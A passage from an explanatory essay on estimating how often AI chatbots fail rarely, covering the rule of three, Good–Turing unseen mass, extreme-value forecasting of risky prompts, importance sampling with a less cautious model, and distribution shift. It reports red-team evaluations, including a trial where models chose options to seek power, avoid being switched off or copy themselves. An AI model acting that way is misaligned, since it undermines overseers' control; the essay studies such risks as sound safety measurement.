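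The effect can be large. Suppose one conversation in 100 is confusing. The chatbot leaks in a tenth of the confusing conversations, the monitor misses a tenth of any leaks in them, and both work perfectly the rest of the time. Tested separately on ordinary conversations, each has an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but the two actually fail together in 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of conversations, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

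IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends testing software statistically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also warns that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI companies can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need 16 days of testing instead of a million years if a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second. However, they warned that somebody also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. To test a chatbot this way, a company needs a reliable grader and a supply of realistic conversations. To bound a failure's rate at one in 10 million, it would need 30 million conversations without that failure,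 about 23 times as many as OpenAI's researchers analysed for all four releases in their study.

### How much remains unseen

The rule of three applies to a failure mode that somebody has already named. A company can also estimate how often its product will fail in ways that nobody has seen, based on the kinds of failure it has already seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

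The company takes n conversations and sorts them by failure mode, counting "no failure" as one more kind. It then counts the kinds that appear exactly once, a number written f₁. Now imagine setting aside one of the n conversations at random. The chance that its kind is missing from all the others is exactly f₁/n, because only a kind with a single example disappears when that example is removed. The next real conversation is in much the same position as the one set aside, so

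unseen mass ≈ f₁/n

where the unseen mass is the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet observed.

The algebra confirms this. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n conversations is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Each term is the probability of a kind multiplied by the chance that it appeared in none of n − 1 conversations. The sum is therefore the expected unseen mass after n − 1 conversations, which for a large sample is practically the same as after n.

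For example, if an audit of 200,000 conversations finds 12 failure modes that each occurred once, the unseen mass is about 12/200,000, or 0.006%. In 100 million real conversations, the company should expect about 6,000 failures of kinds its sample missed. The estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such failure modes instead of 12. But a list of known failures, without counts of how often each occurred, would not give even a rough figure.

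Counting the failure modes that appear exactly once in testing doesn't show how many were missed. The 6,000 cases could come from 60 failure modes that each occur once in a million conversations, or from 6,000 that each occur once in 100 million. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, the count would typically be about 12 either way. The company could reasonably hope to find and fix 60 failure modes after release, but not 6,000.

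The estimate also doesn't measure severity. It would be 0.006% whether the twelve failures were trivial or terrible, and the unseen kinds may be much worse than any on the list.

The estimate also depends on how the company defines a kind. If the auditors combine the 12 single cases into three broad categories of four cases each, f₁ and the estimated unseen mass both fall to zero, although the chatbot is no safer. If they instead count every difference in language, product and wording as a new kind, every conversation is unique, so f₁ equals n and the estimated unseen mass is 100%. The shop could therefore make the estimate look reassuring by using broad categories, just as it could make its list look complete by using vague entries.

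The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has treated automatic software testing as a search for new species, much as an ecologist might survey a forest. A tester feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, and each new behaviour, such as a route through the code that no earlier input had taken, counts as a species. A computer can decide whether two inputs took the same route, so everyone gets the same count. A chatbot's failures have no such natural boundaries, so people have to decide which ones count as the same kind.

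In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea of unseen mass to include situations that appeared in the data too rarely, as well as those that never appeared. They define the blind-spot mass as the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than τ examples, where τ is a chosen threshold. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary unseen mass. They also suggest weighting each situation by the harm a mistake would do there, so that a fall counts for more than a walk, though someone still has to identify a situation before weighting it.

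One test of this used wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. The data were two people's recordings from a public dataset with 14 activities. Dividing each activity by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement raised the number of distinct situations to 78. The blind-spot mass rose too, although the recordings were the same, which shows that the result depends heavily on how situations are categorised.

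Their main finding is less convincing. When they divided another 1,674 recordings still more finely, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. They found almost the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that such blind spots are a general property of machine learning in use. But sorting 275 admissions into detailed diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with fewer than five admissions, so the two figures may agree largely because of how finely the researchers happened to divide each dataset.

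The calculation also used the observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate. This gives a situation with no examples a probability of zero, so the 95% refers only to situations with few examples in the sample, not to unseen ones. A model may also do well in a situation with only two examples, especially if the situation resembles others with many examples. A company could still use the method to decide where to collect more data, but the 95% is not a forecast of how often a product will fail.

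### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that produces no failures can still show which questions are riskier. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the thousandth time. If testers ask each question once, they will probably record both this question and a completely harmless one as passes. They can tell the two apart by measuring the probability of a bad answer.

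Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. **Choose the failure and collect questions.** The tester needs a sample of m questions, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the questions the model will get in use.
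2. **Measure each question's elicitation probability, p.** This is the probability that an answer to that question shows the failure. The tester can ask the question many times, or calculate the probability of a specific bad answer directly from the model.
3. **Convert the probabilities to scores.** The score is ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities so that a straight line can fit them. A higher score means a riskier question.
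4. **Fit a line to the ten highest scores.** If S(ψ) is the share of questions with a score above ψ, the line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the ten points as closely as possible.
5. **Extend the line.** Among n questions, the riskiest should be about the one that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

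An invented example makes the pattern easier to see. Here the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance:

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 | −8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | −2 |
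| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | −1 |

Suppose that among 1,000 questions, the one most likely to get a bad answer gets one with probability 10⁻⁴, and that this exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The highest probability would then be about 10⁻² among 10,000 questions. A developer who tested the first 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no bad answers, yet 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a bad answer a tenth of the time.

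The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line.

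They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers then made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the small sample instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were:

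| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a set level of risk | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, forecast from 1,000 requests | 20 | 320 |

The new method was clearly better, and the second row shows why the choice of curve matters. Both methods started from the same small samples, in which at most a tiny share of requests was risky, yet their forecasts of how many risky requests would appear later differed by a factor of hundreds or more. The bell curve mostly reflects typical requests, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

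An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. For the riskiest request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so for the average to reach 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer would generally prefer a forecast that overestimates the danger to one that underestimates it, but the researchers count overestimation as a bias to correct.

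Those results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 questions at least 100 times and searched the answers for a keyword that signaled a bad answer. Their estimates for the riskiest question were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one question would get a bad answer more than half the time. The probabilities in this trial were much larger, which leaves less room for error when error is measured as a factor.

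The researchers ran a similar trial on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast how many of the instructions would lead the model to choose that option. Their method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 11, compared with about 12,600 for the bell-curve method. But when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods forecast the worst case about equally well. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

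The overall risk can be high even if no single question is very risky. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer. Testers who search only for a question that reliably causes a bad answer would miss this risk.

Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that each point on the line is a different question, so the line may describe how risk varies among the questions in a particular collection more than how the model behaves in any one situation. If the shop collected its questions from polite customers, the line would describe the riskiest questions that polite customers ask.

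The forecasts also rest on only ten points, so a few unusual questions in the sample can change the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the sample. They expect it to work for billions of questions too, but checking would require asking that many. The tester must also know which failure to measure, so the method would not have warned the shop about double refunds.

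### Looking where failures are likely

A tester can also save effort by sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, and then correcting for having done so. Suppose the shop's leaks all happen when somebody asks where a parcel is going, which is 1% of conversations. In a random sample of 10,000, it should expect 0.1 leaks. If it takes all 10,000 from that 1%, it should expect about 10. It then multiplies the observed rate by the group's share of real use:

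10/10,000 × 1% = 1 per 100,000

This is the true rate, and the shop found it with far fewer conversations than a random sample would need. The shop also has ten examples that will help a programmer find the cause.

The correction works only if the shop is right about where leaks happen. To check, it could sample 5,000 conversations about parcels and 5,000 about everything else. If the second group contained no leaks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/5,000 for the other 99% of conversations, or about 59 per 100,000 conversations overall. That is 59 times the rate the shop just estimated. Biased sampling measures failures well where people expect them, but it leaves fewer conversations for detecting failures elsewhere.

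Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of sampling to deployment simulation to find rare failures. OpenAI has also developed LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining. A tool like this can help testers find more failures for the same effort, but they still need the correction to turn the number found into a rate.

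Testers can bias the model instead of the questions. Developers often have a less cautious version of a model, which gives harmful answers much more readily. In importance sampling, the tester collects answers from this version and gives each harmful one a weight:

weight = P / Q

where P is the probability that the real model would write that answer and Q is the probability that the less cautious one would. An answer that the less cautious model is 1,000 times as likely to write therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of answers, estimates the real model's failure rate. Pernice and Aranguri cite a 2026 paper by Angell and colleagues in which this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

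Their own method uses a series of mixtures between the two models. In each mixture, a number α sets how much the real model contributes to the choice of the next word, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The tester measures how often the mixtures give harmful answers and extends the trend to α = 1, which gives an estimate for the real model without waiting for it to fail. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast for the real model would be 0.01%.

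In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small public model, the method was used on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, to pick out those it would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts. It worked as well as plain repetition with up to 30 times fewer answers. This isn't direct evidence that the forecast rates are accurate, because a method can rank requests correctly and still get their rates wrong. The straight-line trend also comes from one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If the same reduction applied to whole conversations, simulating 1 million could be as informative as simulating 30 million, which is enough to learn something useful about a failure that happens once in 10 million.

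Engineers have long estimated the probability of rare events by measuring how close a system comes to failing, such as how near the water in a reservoir gets to the top of a dam. There is no obvious equivalent for a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a measure of closeness from the internal states of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. To turn this measure into a rate for a whole population of users, the tester must also specify η, the fraction of users who are hostile.

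### When future use differs from the sample

Tests of a chatbot cannot predict what fraction of its users will be hostile, and that fraction can change overnight. If a popular video raises the share of customers trying to cheat the shop from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the shop could see a hundred times as many attempts even though the chatbot has not changed.

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the sample. Littlewood and Strigini wrote of conventional software that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues deliberately leave distribution shift out of their study, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new purposes for it as it improves. They suggest repeating the forecast after release with the latest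 real questions, so that a developer can see how close the model is coming to a failure.

A simple extension of the rule of three shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share s of future conversations will be unlike anything in the sample. A clean test gives no information about that share, where the failure rate could be anything up to 100%, so the bound on the overall rate becomes roughly

3/n + s

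If 1 million test conversations produce no failures and future use brings nothing new, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million. If one future conversation in 1,000 is of a new sort, such as a customer sending a photograph for the first time, the bound rises to 1,003 per million, because all of those conversations could fail. Testing 10 million conversations without a failure would lower it only to about 1,000 per million.
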